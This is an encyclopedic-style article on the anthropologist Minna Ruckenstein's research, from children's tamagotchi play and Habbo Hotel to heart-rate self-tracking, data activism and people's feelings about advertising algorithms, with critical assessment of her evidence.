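# Minna Ruckenstein: from the anthropology of children's consumer culture to the study of algorithms

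## Training, posts and fieldwork with children

Minna Ruckenstein is a Finnish anthropologist who studies how people live with digital technology. She is Professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at the University of Helsinki, where she works at the Centre for Consumer Society Research. She also directs a research group called the Datafied Life Collaboratory, according to *Minna Ruckenstein* (2025), a profile by GESDA, the Geneva foundation on whose anticipation committee she sits. Readers outside Finland are most likely to know her for *The Feel of Algorithms*, a book built on people's own accounts. The University of Helsinki's *New Book* page describes it as a study of what it means to experience algorithms emotionally. Her earlier research was on children's toys, their money and the online worlds where they spent their free time.

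Three terms recur throughout this work. Ethnography is research into how people live and think, done by spending time with them, observing them and talking with them at length. Datafication means turning activities, bodies and relationships into digital data that someone can store, analyse and sell. An algorithmic system consists of an algorithm and the data, hardware, people, decisions and institutional routines that make it work. A clerk who checks what the software proposes is therefore as much a part of the system as the code is.

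### Posts and early publications

By 2008 Ruckenstein held a doctorate and gave social and cultural anthropology at the University of Helsinki as her affiliation. In August 2013 her Finnish publisher, Gaudeamus, introduced her in the press release *Mielitekoja ja vaihtoharrastuksia* as a doctor of philosophy and senior researcher at Kuluttajatutkimuskeskus, the consumer research centre, who had studied children's relation to money, toys, technology and food. She was an associate professor by 2021, when the German computer science society, Gesellschaft für Informatik, listed her among its speakers on the page *Minna Ruckenstein*. She used the same title in her 2022 statement to the Finnish Parliament, *Tulevaisuusvaliokuntien maailmankokous*. She was a professor by 2023. The bookseller WHSmith describes her as one in its listing for *The Feel of Algorithms*, which gives a release date of 13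 June that year.

The Centre for Consumer Society Research, which keeps the name Kuluttajatutkimuskeskus in Finnish, is part of the University of Helsinki's Faculty of Social Sciences, according to the profile of *Salla-Maaria Laaksonen*, a senior researcher there. It brings together people who would elsewhere work in separate departments, so an anthropologist interested in what children do with a branded toy fits in easily. The university's *For the media* page lists the centre's staff as experts on the history of single-use products, consumer economics and perceptions of health. An older *For the media* page also lists Mika Pantzar as an expert on the data economy and the "taming of technology".

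Her first publications were in more traditional anthropology. With Marie-Louise Karttunen she edited *On Foreign Ground* (2007), a 209-page collection and the first volume in the Finnish Literature Society's anthropological series. The contributors wrote about religious practice, migration, memory and sense of place, in settings "from Ghana to Karelia, from India to Italy", according to the bookseller's page, Tiedekirja's *On Foreign Ground*. Digital technology is not among those themes. Her other books, listed in the National Library of Finland's undated author record, *Ruckenstein, Minna*, include a book of stories from Silicon Valley, a study of power relations and fear of violence among the inmates of a closed prison, and a business title, *Forget innovation*. She also contributed to volumes on the culture of money and on working abroad.

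### Virtual pets in a Helsinki kindergarten

Between January and May 2008 Ruckenstein observed five- to seven-year-olds in a Helsinki kindergarten, and published a research report on them the same year. She concentrated on the weekly toy day, when children brought toys from home, presented them to the teacher and the other children, and then played with them as they liked. The children sometimes negotiated beforehand who would bring what. Toy day suited her purpose because it brought the commercial culture of childhood into an educational institution, where she could observe it.

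The children's toys were divided by sex, as they are in a toy shop. Girls brought Barbie and Bratz dolls, ponies and virtual pets, while boys brought Pokémon figures, cars and trucks. Only soft toys belonged to both. The tamagotchi was the only girls' toy that clearly attracted the boys, who liked it because it had games on it. It is an egg-shaped computer with three buttons, on which a digital animal eats, sleeps, needs discipline and leaves droppings for its owner to clean up. It went on sale in Japan in December 1996 and reached Finland the following year, where it sold out quickly with virtually no marketing.

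The anthropologist Anne Allison had already written about the tamagotchi in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book on Japanese toys and their success abroad. She attributed that success mainly to care. Owners meet the pet's repeated demands, and these chores produce an attachment that Allison called techno-intimacy. In Japan, where the public worried about lonely and overburdened children, the toy trade promoted such attachments as healing. Following Arjun Appadurai, a theorist of globalisation, Allison also argued much more broadly that portable toys with changeable identities match the experience of people whose lives have become mobile and fragmented, and that such toys feed a "global imagination".

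Ruckenstein thought the evidence too narrow for that conclusion. Allison had studied Japan as the producer and the United States as the market, which made her work a good history of dealings between the two countries but a weak basis for global claims. Ruckenstein also doubted that anyone could work out a toy's meaning from the toy and the period it came from. She preferred to watch how particular children used particular toys. She cited Elizabeth Chin's fieldwork with African American girls who braided the blond hair of their white Barbies, a use that studying the doll alone would not have predicted.

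A conversation Ruckenstein noted on 28 March 2008 shows what watching children could add to listening to them. A girl she calls Mia (all the names are pseudonyms) said that she played with her tamagotchi, earned points and then went shopping with them. Lisa said that she did not play with hers but took care of it. Mia answered that she did that too, but sometimes she pressed the buttons as if it were a computer. When Ruckenstein watched the girls, they pressed buttons eagerly and chased higher scores, much as the boys did. The games excited them much more than the caretaking did, but they played this down in front of adults. In her view, the girls knew that adults often complained about computer games, mostly in relation to boys, and had learned that looking after a pet earned more approval.

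So care mattered in Helsinki too, but unlike in Allison's account, it mattered because it made a digital toy respectable. Ruckenstein thought the Japanese language of healing sounded almost offensive to Finns, because it assumes that children are already wounded, and remarked that the usual Finnish remedy for an unhappy child would be a walk in the woods. Nordic ideas of a good childhood favour sticks and stones over plastic and screens. Adults with such ideas accept a machine that has to be fed and cleaned up after more easily than a machine for playing games.

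Ruckenstein also differed from Allison in her account of the play itself. Allison saw the tamagotchi as holding together incompatible things, the real and the imaginary. Ruckenstein described Eva on a sofa with Maria and Tom leaning in to see the small screen. Eva announced that they had a hundred points and could soon buy something, then told the others to hold their noses because the pet had pooped. They did, and she cleaned up. When they went looking for food to buy, Eva pressed a button too fast and got the first food on the menu. Maria concluded that they had to go on playing because the money had run out. The play moved between a score, a smell and a purchase within a few minutes, and none of the three children treated these changes as crossings between worlds. Ruckenstein called the two sides of this play the organic and the digital, and proposed that the toy gave children practice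 in moving between them. In her reading, the tamagotchi prepares children for a mobile, fragmented life rather than reflecting one they already lead.

Ruckenstein never saw a child play with a virtual pet alone for long. Others followed the player and commented, and a pet with no audience soon lost its appeal. She borrowed the term "discourse community" for these groups, which form around talking about toys as well as playing with them, and in which children exchanged knowledge. When Ruckenstein bought a tamagotchi, she found no instructions in the package. Two five-year-old girls showed a boy of their age how the buttons worked, and that same afternoon he was able to explain feeding and cleaning to Ruckenstein. She suspected that the manufacturer had left the instructions out on purpose to make children teach one another. This remains a guess, since she had not studied the company, though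 Allison had reported that Pokémon's makers designed it to get isolated children trading.

Some girls would not try the game even when another child offered it, because they might not master it quickly enough while the others watched. A couple complained that the pictures went by too fast. Allison had interviewed fans, and Ruckenstein used these girls to argue that a study of fans misses everyone who has not yet become one, along with the frustration and embarrassment that a child must get through first.

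Fieldwork on this scale suits some questions well. Girls told adults that they loved looking after virtual pets, and Ruckenstein would probably have recorded that answer if she had relied on questionnaires or interviews. She could correct it because she was sitting on the floor while they played. One kindergarten is also enough to cast doubt on a claim about children everywhere, because if care is the key to the toy's appeal worldwide, it should be the key in Helsinki too.

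The fieldwork is a poor basis for other conclusions, including some that Ruckenstein drew. Five months in one institution cannot show how common the behaviour was among Finnish children, or whether the tamagotchi prepared them for anything later. Testing the latter would require a comparison with children who had no such toy and a follow-up some years later. Many of the girls had siblings and fathers who played computer games, so the toy may have had little to do with their ease around screens. Ruckenstein's remarks on Finnish parents and nature draw on other scholars' work and general cultural knowledge, and she interviewed no parents for them. She criticised Allison for generalising from Japan and the United States to the whole world, but she generalised just as far from one Helsinki kindergarten when she concluded that the pet introduces children to a "globally cherished and hegemonic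 idea" about the consumer economy. Her own presence also mattered, because the children decided how much an adult would see. At one point Maria told her not to follow them.

Ruckenstein returned to the subject in *Toying with the world: children, virtual pets and the value of mobility* (2010), an article in the journal *Childhood*. Mobility had been half of Allison's explanation, as the condition Japanese toys supposedly responded to. Ruckenstein's 2008 report had treated it as something children rehearse, and the article's subtitle makes it central, as a value in its own right.

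### Habbo Hotel and the work of playing

After the virtual pet, a toy with a computer in it, Ruckenstein studied Habbo Hotel, which existed only online. The Finnish company Sulake opened it in 2000 as a virtual world for teenagers, where each user has an avatar, furnishes rooms, chats and plays games. When Martínez (2014) described it in *‘This One’s for VIP Users!’*, it had 273 million registered users and five million visitors a month by the company's count. Sulake put the average age at thirteen, which was also the minimum age, but many users were younger. Entry was free, and between 85 and 90 per cent of the income came from small payments for virtual goods such as furniture.

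While that research was under way, Ruckenstein (2010) set out the theory behind it in *Currencies and Capitalisms on the Internet*. She began from the old anthropological position that people everywhere buy, sell and give for reasons that come from their culture, and that the self-interested individual of economics textbooks is one culture's idea of a person. She argued that it therefore makes no sense to separate a "virtual economy" from the real one, because offline exchange also depends on shared imaginings. Her example was money. Companies issue special currencies and try to confine them to their virtual worlds, but users have always found ways to trade them for ordinary money, often on auction sites. Linden Lab, the owner of the virtual world Second Life, accepted this trade and tied its linden dollar to the US dollar, after which residents took up banking, property dealing and speculation.

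Supply and demand can explain that, but Ruckenstein was more interested in users who built things and gave them away. To explain them, she used the anthropologist David Graeber's definition of value, in which an action has value when its place in some larger social whole, real or imagined, makes it meaningful to the person. A virtual sofa is worth having for the standing and company it may bring. She cited a 2008 survey in which Habbo users valued being well respected above any other aspect of future life.

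Ruckenstein took the phrase "creationist capitalism", meaning an economy that treats creativity as labour, from Tom Boellstorff, the ethnographer of Second Life. The name alludes to the idea that each user becomes a minor creator god. In this kind of business the firm supplies a space and the customers fill it. Children in Habbo made barbershops, police stations, hospitals, cruise ships and adoption centres, which attracted other children, and Sulake depended on their purchases for its income. Ruckenstein argued that this was production, although neither the children nor their parents would have called it work, and that it unsettles the modern view of childhood as a time of leisure in which nothing of economic value gets made. Users also paid to do it, a paradox she took from the game researcher Celia Pearce.

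The essay contains little evidence about children. Its detailed material on Second Life comes from Boellstorff and another anthropologist, Thomas Malaby, and Habbo appears only in short illustrations. In a 2011 article, Ruckenstein provided a case study of Habbo, examining how Sulake's practices and ideas shaped children's experiences on the site. The article considers children's social wishes together with a company's profits, which research on childhood had tended to treat separately. It connects the two through prosumption, a mixture of producing and consuming. One of her key findings was that Sulake had "created a child-friendly environment". In her account, the company treated children as people with wishes in the present, whereas parents and teachers tend to see them as future adults. She also asked whether firms were more willing than the rest of society to claim that they recognised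 and empathised with children.

Buckingham and Rodríguez (2013) criticized that finding in *Learning about Power and Citizenship in an Online Virtual World*. They granted that Ruckenstein was aware of the profit motive but objected that she took company representatives' statements largely at face value, including the claim that the world was in its users' hands. They read 2,650 posts on seven user forums, written in English and Spanish, and concentrated on users whom Habbo had banned. Many did not know what they had done. Sulake notified them by automatic email and took a week to reply to one user, threatening to ignore any further message. Because the company relied on users to report each other, some made false reports or blackmailed others by threatening to make them. Buckingham and Rodríguez compared the arrangement to a totalitarian state.

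People who write on a forum about being banned are a selected group, and Buckingham and Rodríguez did not count how often each reason for expulsion occurred, so the posts are not evidence of what ordinary use of Habbo was like. They are strong evidence that the company kept control, because it could expel users without a proper explanation, however rarely it did so. Martínez reached a similar view after spending about two hours a day in the English and Swedish versions during February and March 2012 and interviewing one Sulake designer. She found that users could talk and shop but decide very little, and that the company used children's need for status among their peers to sell them things. Some children responded by begging other avatars for goods. Martínez called Habbo a "panopticon-like shopping mall" and counted Ruckenstein among the optimists.

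The label fits the 2011 article better than the 2010 essay. In the essay, Ruckenstein warned that an emphasis on play and creativity makes online economies look free of hierarchy, and she asked researchers to pay much more attention to power. Her critics did this, and their results differ from hers in good part because they worked from different vantage points. Someone who studies a company's practices learns how its staff picture children and what they hope to offer them, which is worth knowing because few outsiders get to see it. But for judging whether the children received what the staff intended, the forum posts and hours of observation are better evidence than anything Sulake's employees could say.

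Digital technology thus entered Ruckenstein's research by way of play, some time before she took up self-tracking and personal data. Habbo had already confronted her with a company that earned its living from what people did on its site for reasons of their own. In *Spatial Extensions of Childhood* (2013), an article that runs from toy worlds to online communities, she wrote of "the corporate value of sociality". The playworker Chris Martin later borrowed the phrase for the owners of social media, in Martin's *Are smart phones really the death of children’s play?*

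### *Lapsuus ja talous*

The Finnish book *Lapsuus ja talous* (Childhood and the economy), published in August 2013, brought these arguments to general readers and gave offline trade as much space as virtual worlds. According to Gaudeamus's summary, adults see the modern child as an innocent victim who needs protection from the market, and this fixed view keeps them from noticing how much children know about economic life. Its questions include where money comes from, what children spend it on, what the rules of swapping are, whether swapping exposes children to extortion, and why middle-class parents buy more useful toys than poor parents do. A more provocative question is whether children could join working life to help fill a future labour shortage.

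Ruckenstein describes boys trading Lego figures under their desks and in doorways, out of sight of adults, who may forbid the trade because belongings get lost and ownership becomes unclear. Card collectors learn about supply and demand, how to take risks, and how to get others to do what they want. They also learn what it is like to cheat or be cheated. Children's ideas about money reflect their households. Some regard a mother's money as the family's and a father's as his own. When asked who is rich, they name a friend of their father's, a millionaire, royalty, a pirate captain, Scrooge McDuck or Santa Claus.

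In the book, Ruckenstein also returns to the dispute over Habbo. She writes that companies address children as children and offer them reciprocity, a chance to take part and a space independent of parents and educators. Buckingham and Rodríguez attacked a similar view in the same year. But she also points out that firms value children because they are far more credible advocates for a brand than any marketing department, and that everyone benefits from child labour somewhere in the world through the low price of goods. She concludes that children need new kinds of encouragement to examine their own relation to money, markets and consumer culture. Her observations of swapping suggest that they already have experience to examine, since a child who trades cards under a desk is following rules, judging prices and working out whom to trust. The observations do not show whether children who trade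 cards well handle money any better as adults.

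## Studies of self-tracking and personal data

Ruckenstein had already started work on heart monitors when *Lapsuus ja talous* came out in August 2013. In spring 2012 she, Mika Pantzar and Veera Mustonen asked people in the Helsinki area to wear measuring devices for about a week and then talk about the results. Tekes, the Finnish innovation agency, funded the project, which belonged to the National Consumer Research Centre. Trackers were a new consumer product, and Ruckenstein wanted to know what people do with them once they have them, which she had also asked about virtual pets.

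Ruckenstein wrote much of the early work with Pantzar. Her later collaborators included Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who studies the design of wearable technology; Sarah Pink, an ethnographer then at RMIT University in Melbourne; and Tuukka Lehtiniemi, a Helsinki researcher who studies the data economy. With them she moved from studying gadgets to studying datafication in general.

### Eight days with a heart monitor

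The study had 36 participants, 21 women and 15 men aged 28 to 52, all healthy and most of them employed. It ran in two rounds of twenty people, with four taking part in both. Each participant wore a wristwatch that measured activity and a Firstbeat monitor attached to the chest with two electrodes. The monitor recorded heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats. A heart under stress adjusts less to its surroundings, so its rhythm varies less, and Firstbeat's software uses this to estimate stress and recovery.

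Participants wore the monitor day and night, except when showering or swimming, for eight days on average. Most kept diaries, and Ruckenstein emailed them during this period to ask how it felt. They could not see any data until afterwards, when they received a chart with stress in red, recovery in green, exercise in blue and everything in between in white. Groups of five to eight then discussed their charts with the researchers and a hired coach. In the second round, Ruckenstein also went through the charts with participants individually.

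In a 2014 article on the study, she called such a chart a "data double". The term comes from the surveillance researchers Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson, who used it for the profile that an institution assembles from streams of data about a person and then acts on. Ruckenstein wanted to know what happens when people see their own data doubles.

Participants mostly tried to match the chart to what they had done during the day. One woman found that hoovering coincided with recovery. Others recovered while folding laundry, mending a bicycle or reading a bedtime story, and started to value these chores more. A man whose stress fell as the office emptied began coming to work before eight. Participants tended to regard the chart as more factual than their own impressions. They were also curious about the white patches in it, which appeared during meditation, gallery visits and play with children,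 as if the important things in life escaped measurement. Some of the patches had technical causes, such as a loose electrode or the controlled breathing of yoga, which the software could not analyse.

These failures annoyed people, but they still trusted the device, and many wanted another round of measurements. *Narratives in Numbers* cites Ruckenstein's data doubles in discussing the worry that tracking splits people into fragments. Her participants noticed that the charts left out much of life, but their usual remedy was more tracking.

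### Tiina's email

Pantzar and Ruckenstein, in *Living the metrics* (2017), returned to the same 36 people and told some of their stories at greater length. A woman they call Tiina, who worked in adult education, had joined the study because she had started to cry during a meeting some months earlier. Her chart showed very little green during working hours and a red peak every day before ten in the morning, when she opened her work email. She said that she did not yet know what to make of this, and that finding out how stressed she was had made her more stressed. But she also saw that she recovered at her desk while eating a snack, looking at Facebook or reading private messages, and she began to value those idle moments.

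The chart is Tiina's data double, a version of her working week made from heartbeats, which leaves out the meeting and whatever was in the messages. Pantzar and Ruckenstein call what she did with it "situated objectivity", a term Schüll had suggested to them. They explain it using two scientific ideals described by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. Under mechanical objectivity, which became dominant in the mid-nineteenth century, an instrument should record the world without human interpretation. Trained judgement, which gained influence in the twentieth, lets an expert interpret what the instrument has recorded. Tiina drew on both. She accepted the red peak as a fact about her body. She then interpreted it much as a radiologist reads a scan, though her expertise was in her own job, and judged the measurement by whether it made sense of her day.

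This describes well how people use such charts, but it cannot establish whether they use them correctly. Marjo, a mother of two, learned that shouting fights with her husband registered as physiological recovery. A younger man, whose quarrels with his girlfriend did not show on his chart, wondered whether keeping things in might be more stressful. Perhaps quarrels are less taxing than people suppose, or perhaps the software measures them wrongly. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to Firstbeat's algorithm. They accepted it as valid enough for their purpose and told participants that they could not vouch for its accuracy. A physician who had studied the measurements advised that absorbed, productive work and harmful stress often both appear in red. Someone who rearranges a working day because of such a chart may have thought about it carefully and still be acting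 on an error.

The volunteers were also an unusual group. A third of them exercised at least four times a week, and Ruckenstein had to limit the number of keen athletes. People in poorer condition who suspected they were overstressed or drinking too much were likely to decline. These are the people health campaigns most try to reach, and the study does not show how they would have reacted to a week of red bars. Even some volunteers had little use for their measurements. Inka, recently divorced after twenty years of marriage, already knew she slept badly and found the measurements too remote from the questions she was facing.

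Unlike people who buy a tracker in a shop, the study's participants had a coach, a discussion group and an anthropologist who wrote to ask how things were going. Much of the reflection that Ruckenstein observed took place in conversations that she and her colleagues had arranged, so it is hard to say how much of it people would do alone. The study also did not follow participants for long enough to show whether new habits lasted. Firstbeat and Vivago supplied the devices they made, and Ruckenstein acknowledged that this made the research part of the market it was studying. Both articles draw on the same participants, so the second does not replicate the first.

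### Promises and the literature on them

In *Beyond the Quantified Self* (2017), Ruckenstein and Pantzar examined what enthusiasts had led people to expect from self-tracking devices, using coverage in the technology magazine *Wired* from 2008 to 2012. The Quantified Self is a movement that began in California in 2008, whose members measure themselves and present the results to one another. *Wired* was among its main promoters. Ruckenstein and Pantzar identified four connected themes in the magazine's use of the term "Quantified Self": transparency, the hope of making the body and its habits visible; optimization, the wish to improve them; feedback loops, in which people receive their own data and adjust what they do; and biohacking, which treats the body as something to experiment on. Together the themes promote what Ruckenstein and Pantzar call a dataist paradigm, in which people rethink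 life in terms of data. The two researchers also found that *Wired* captured some of the desires behind self-tracking but played down others.

A magazine's promises do not show how many readers believed them, but the Helsinki participants had arrived with similar hopes. One woman, a supermarket cashier, expected the monitor to reveal what set off her craving for sweets, and a man wanted to know what a particular recovery drink did to him. The device was not suited to answering either question. Instead, the measurements raised questions people had not thought of asking, which Pantzar and Ruckenstein counted among their most important findings. The cashier ended up wondering why her body recovered while she was studying. Pantzar and Ruckenstein concluded that people live "with numbers" rather than "by numbers", the slogan *Wired* had favoured. They also stressed that people respond emotionally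 to their numbers, with relief or anxiety. Researchers have since written a good deal about such feelings, and *Data Feelings and Everyday Affects* (2026) responds to calls for new methods of studying them.

In 2017 Ruckenstein and Schüll published a review of research on the datafication of health, concentrating on clinics and self-care. They grouped the research under three headings. "Datafied power" covers surveillance and how institutions govern people through data about them. "Living with data" covers what people do with their measurements, and includes Ruckenstein's own studies. "Data–human mediations" covers how devices, software and users shape one another. The review places critics of surveillance alongside ethnographers of everyday life, although the two groups often study different situations. Ruckenstein and Schüll were sceptical of the industry's claims, and the Society for Medical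 Anthropology's *Datafied Care* quotes their judgement that the vision behind digital health is "mostly speculative, promissory, and, as yet, unrealized".

Ruckenstein illustrated the contrast between those situations for general readers in the Kone Foundation's *The healing powers of data* (April 2017). She wrote that analytics companies can profile customers by their medication, social networks or exercise, and that predictive models can calculate whether schoolchildren will take up smoking, drop out or become obese. Schoolchildren may never learn that such predictions exist, whereas Tiina could at least look at her chart and dispute what it showed.

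### A gap nobody could explain

The review urged researchers to try applied work and data activism, and to study datafication beyond health. Ruckenstein was already doing both. Outside health, she belonged to Citizen Mindscapes, a group that was preparing the messages of Suomi24, a Finnish discussion forum, for social research. Tens of millions of messages from fifteen years had accumulated on the servers of the media company Aller as a by-product of running the site, and Aller had decided to open them to researchers.

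When the group plotted the number of messages over time, they noticed an odd gap in 2004–2005 and a sudden spike on one day in July 2009. The researchers first suspected that something dramatic had happened that day and set off a surge of discussion, but Aller's employees remembered that a spam bot had flooded the forum. Nobody at the company could tell them anything about the gap.

This is one of three cases in *Broken data* (2018), which Pink and Ruckenstein wrote with Robert Willim and Melisa Duque. The article grew out of a 2016 workshop in Copenhagen and a position paper by Pink, Ruckenstein and colleagues in *Data Ethnographies 5* that same year. They call data "broken" because data are always partial and people must keep mending them to make them useful. They present the term as a metaphor, and Ruckenstein, in *Broken data and unexpected research questions*, likewise treats such metaphors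 as partial ways of framing a subject.

The Suomi24 collection shows that incomplete data can still be useful, depending on the purpose. Some messages from 2004–2005 are missing, which would seriously mislead a statistician tracking the volume of discussion. The gap matters little to a linguist searching for examples of a word, and the Language Bank of Finland had already made the collection available for such searches. Researchers can exclude a spam bot once they know of it, but asking around will not recover lost messages. Moderation leaves less obvious gaps. Aller's moderators removed advertisements and posts that advocated violence, so anyone measuring hostility on the forum would be measuring only what the moderators had let through. The group also decided to work on a frozen copy so that the data would stop changing while they studied it.

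Pink and colleagues go further and conclude that data cannot have "objectively reliable predictive qualities", but their cases do not support this. An analyst can test whether flawed data predict something well enough by comparing predictions with later events, and many useful forecasts rest on patchy records. The cases do support the more modest conclusion that researchers should find out how a data set was produced before trusting a pattern in it, since without that conversation at Aller they might have mistaken a spam bot's activity for part of the history of Finnish public opinion.

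### "My data" and "our data"

Ruckenstein's applied work was with MyData, an initiative that grew out of an Open Knowledge Finland working group. Its supporters want individuals to decide how others use the data that shops, employers, health services and social media companies hold about them. They want people to be able to obtain these data in a machine-readable form, use them, pass them on or have them deleted. *The social imaginaries of data activism* (2019) draws on Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's time among the activists from 2014 to 2018. The two researchers worked with developers in three research projects, followed a Facebook group of 450 members, and helped to organise the annual conferences in Helsinki, the first of which attracted 700 people in 2016.

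Their article contrasts two social imaginaries, the philosopher Charles Taylor's term for people's shared ideas of how society works and ought to work. In the technological imaginary, personal data are a resource that organisations have monopolised. The proposed remedy is better infrastructure centred on the individual, with personal data stores, common standards and tools for granting or refusing permission. The socio-critical imaginary, which Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein recognised as their own, focuses on power and relations between people. In this view, new infrastructure alone does not change who profits from data or how they use the knowledge they gain, and one person's choice about data affects others.

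The difference matters in practice when someone proposes letting people sell their data, an idea that some in MyData found attractive. From the technological side this looks fair, since companies already make money from the same information. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein replied that privacy could become something only the wealthy can afford, while poorer people trade their data for basic services, and that illness might become a source of income. They also cited the argument that privacy is a common good, which individual decisions can erode. If most of an insurer's customers sold it their exercise records, for example, the few who refused would look as though they had something to hide.

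Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein took part in the activism they were studying. At the first joint meetings they sat uncomfortably through many slides about databases and data flows, while the developers asked them for solutions. In 2017 they and Valerie Peugeot of Orange Labs ran a conference track called "Our Data", and their article ends with collective remedies such as shared rules on acceptable use, data commons, cooperatives and organised refusal to share. They report growing interest in such ideas among participants, though they presumably created some of that interest themselves. They do not count how many activists held each view, and they say that individuals moved between the two.

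In *Data agency at stake* (2019), Lehtiniemi and Haapoja examined competing ideas of equal participation in material from a formative MyData event. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, Lehtiniemi called relying on people's power as market actors a "precarious starting point" and encouraged activists to experiment with collective governance.

### The surveillance objection

From interviews, magazine pages and forum data, Ruckenstein and her co-authors repeatedly concluded that numbers mean little until people interpret them, and that people do so in ways designers did not plan. The agreement across such different materials gives this conclusion some support. But the methods also favour it, because people who are asked at length what a chart means to them will come up with meanings.

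Someone who criticizes self-tracking as surveillance could accept all these findings and still object. The sociologist Deborah Lupton argued in 2013 that such technologies serve mainly to make individuals responsible for their own health, in keeping with neoliberal government. Some of the Helsinki material fits her argument well. One mother barely in her thirties wanted to stay healthy so that she would not be at other people's mercy in old age. When the charts showed signs of trouble at work, some people came in earlier, a woman who already avoided her supervisor wondered how else she might cope, and Tiina began to think more kindly about her life. In the published accounts, the employees are the ones who adjust. The Society for Medical Anthropology reports that Schüll challenged Lupton's reading and thought datafication was the more useful concept. Pantzar and Ruckenstein acknowledged that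 they had deliberately played down the coercive side of health data to bring out people's ability to interpret it, and warned that the result could be too optimistic.

The participants' lack of worry is weak evidence that the monitoring was harmless. They joked about being laboratory rats or living in the Big Brother house, but they had consented to a study by a public research centre, and monitoring by an employer or insurer would have been different. *Personal metrics* describes how self-trackers feel about companies' use of their data. Some trust the companies, while others are resigned, think their data worthless to anyone else, or believe that the innocent have nothing to hide, but people with any of these views can still be harmed.

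Pink's fieldwork for *Broken data* offers a possible reply. She and Vaike Fors studied 18 self-trackers in Australia and Sweden. One of them, David, had a wearable that did not record cycling, so he carried it in his jeans pocket to collect at least some steps. He had stopped recording his swims because he got no reward for them, and he felt no duty to give the company accurate data. He remarked that if everybody did the same, its data might be "completely compromised". That would be awkward for the company, but it could be worse for David if someone later used the record to judge how active he was.

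In *Living with Data*, Kennedy (2018) proposed bringing data researchers and activists together through the study of everyday experience, which is close to what Ruckenstein had been doing. Such studies are strongest on data that people can see. Learning what an insurer or a school does with a profile requires studying those institutions directly.

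## Interviews about living with algorithms

Unlike Tiina with her stress chart, people who use Facebook or Google see only the result of the tracking, such as an advertisement or a list of posts, and have to guess why it appeared. In 2017 researchers led by Ruckenstein began asking people in Helsinki about these guesses and the feelings that went with them. *The Feel of Algorithms* is based mainly on such interviews.

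### Advertisements that know too much and too little

Julia Granroth carried out the interviews that summer for a project called Becoming Data Citizens, and describes them in her master's thesis in anthropology, *Technological Imaginaries and Technological Determinism* (2020). She spoke to 25 people with an ordinary user's knowledge of technology, 14 women and 11 men aged 19 to 56, most of them between 25 and 30. They included a chef, a photographer, a practical nurse, a postdoctoral researcher, students and unemployed people. She found the first participants through her own Facebook network, and they led her to others. She asked whether they knew what algorithms were, when they noticed them, how they reacted and whether they tried to influence them.

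Many interviewees had noticed algorithms through targeted advertising, which became the subject of *Algorithms, advertising and the intimacy of surveillance* (Ruckenstein and Granroth 2020). The article reports that consumers object to creepy advertisements that follow their activities, but also expect advertisers to anticipate their needs and plans better. The "intimacy of surveillance" in the title covers both of these contradictory reactions. Tracking that disturbs people can also give them the pleasure of being "seen" by the market.

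Ruckenstein later described a typical case to the journalist Johanna Vehkoo, reported in *Different Routes* (Vehkoo 2022). Advertisements for pregnancy tests and fertility treatments irritate women who cannot conceive or do not want children. They would hardly notice such an advertisement in a newspaper, but on social media it interrupts a stream of personal content and seems to be about them. Ruckenstein said that Finnish data sets are in practice too small to identify individual women who want to get pregnant, so advertisers go by age, gender and place of residence. If so, these women feel exposed by companies that know very little about them.

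Users see only the advertisements that reach them, so they cannot confirm how those advertisements were targeted. In 2018 Granroth interviewed nine digital marketers and went back to five of the original group who knew something about marketing. A few of the marketers said they built audiences by finding people whose interests or social networks resembled those of the people a client wanted to reach, which is a finer method than sorting by age and gender. The interviews are good evidence that advertisements often seemed crude to the people who received them, but they do not show how crude the targeting was.

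The marketers also showed none of the first group's emotional reactions and regarded algorithms as tools for their work. This suggests that the feelings depend a good deal on a person's position. The difference may also reflect the questions, since Granroth asked the marketers about their jobs.

Ruckenstein and Granroth ended by arguing that people who try, usually alone with their devices, to understand systems that keep changing are living with "failed social arrangements in need of urgent repair", and they called for collective responses. They cited everyday distress and paranoia as evidence. The interviewees appear calmer in Granroth's thesis. Most were not acutely worried because they felt there was nothing they could do, and they found surveillance by states more troubling than surveillance by companies. Resignation may also be a sign that something has gone wrong, but it differs from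 paranoia and probably needs a different remedy.

### Autonomy in two kinds of relation

*Dimensions of autonomy in human–algorithm relations* (2022), which Ruckenstein wrote with Laura Savolainen, a doctoral student she supervised with Mika Pantzar, began in 2020 as a review of research on everyday life with algorithms, as Savolainen explains in *Who is the algorithm?* (2023). It contains no new interviews. The two noticed that authors kept returning to the same opposition, with critics describing algorithms as being in control and researchers of everyday life replying that people resist, adjust to and exploit them. They wanted to know what it would take to live well with algorithms, so they turned to the philosophical literature on autonomy, the ability to act on motives and values that one recognises on reflection as one's own.

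Savolainen and Ruckenstein distinguish two ways in which people relate to algorithms. In the instrumental relation, an algorithm enforces rules in the background. A user who thinks a platform is hiding her posts tries to work out the rule and get round it, so her autonomy depends on being able to understand and counteract the system. In the intimate relation, people carry the technology with them, confide in it and use it to shape who they are. Here, they write, the search for autonomy arises from "disturbance and comfort in a position of vulnerability". Knowing the rules helps less in this relation, because a system that predicts from past data can work against a person's efforts to change even if the person knows exactly how it does so.

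The distinction helps explain why Granroth's interviewees wanted contradictory things, since someone may want distance from an enforcer of rules and closeness from a companion. But it is an interpretation of other people's studies and does not independently confirm the advertising research. Savolainen and Ruckenstein concluded that individual tactics are precarious and that effective resistance would require people to organise. Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) have since extended the discussion to journalism, pointing out that algorithms may support readers' autonomy by narrowing down an overwhelming supply of information, but may also threaten it by restricting choice in ways readers cannot see.

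### Maisa and the insurance salesperson

Ruckenstein opens *The Feel of Algorithms* with a fifty-year-old practical nurse and mother she calls Maisa. Maisa mentioned on Facebook that one of her children had broken an ankle. When a second child later broke an ankle too, she posted another update, asking how anyone could have such bad luck. That day an insurance salesperson contacted her to offer extra accident cover, explaining that an ankle may break. Maisa wondered whether the company had learned what she had written.

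The insurer probably had not used a Facebook post to target the parent. Ruckenstein notes that Finnish insurers may not use Facebook posts for personalised marketing, and that the story may not be strictly factual. Coincidence is enough to explain the call, because insurers regularly sell accident cover to parents, and a parent remembers the call that comes on the day of an accident and forgets the others.

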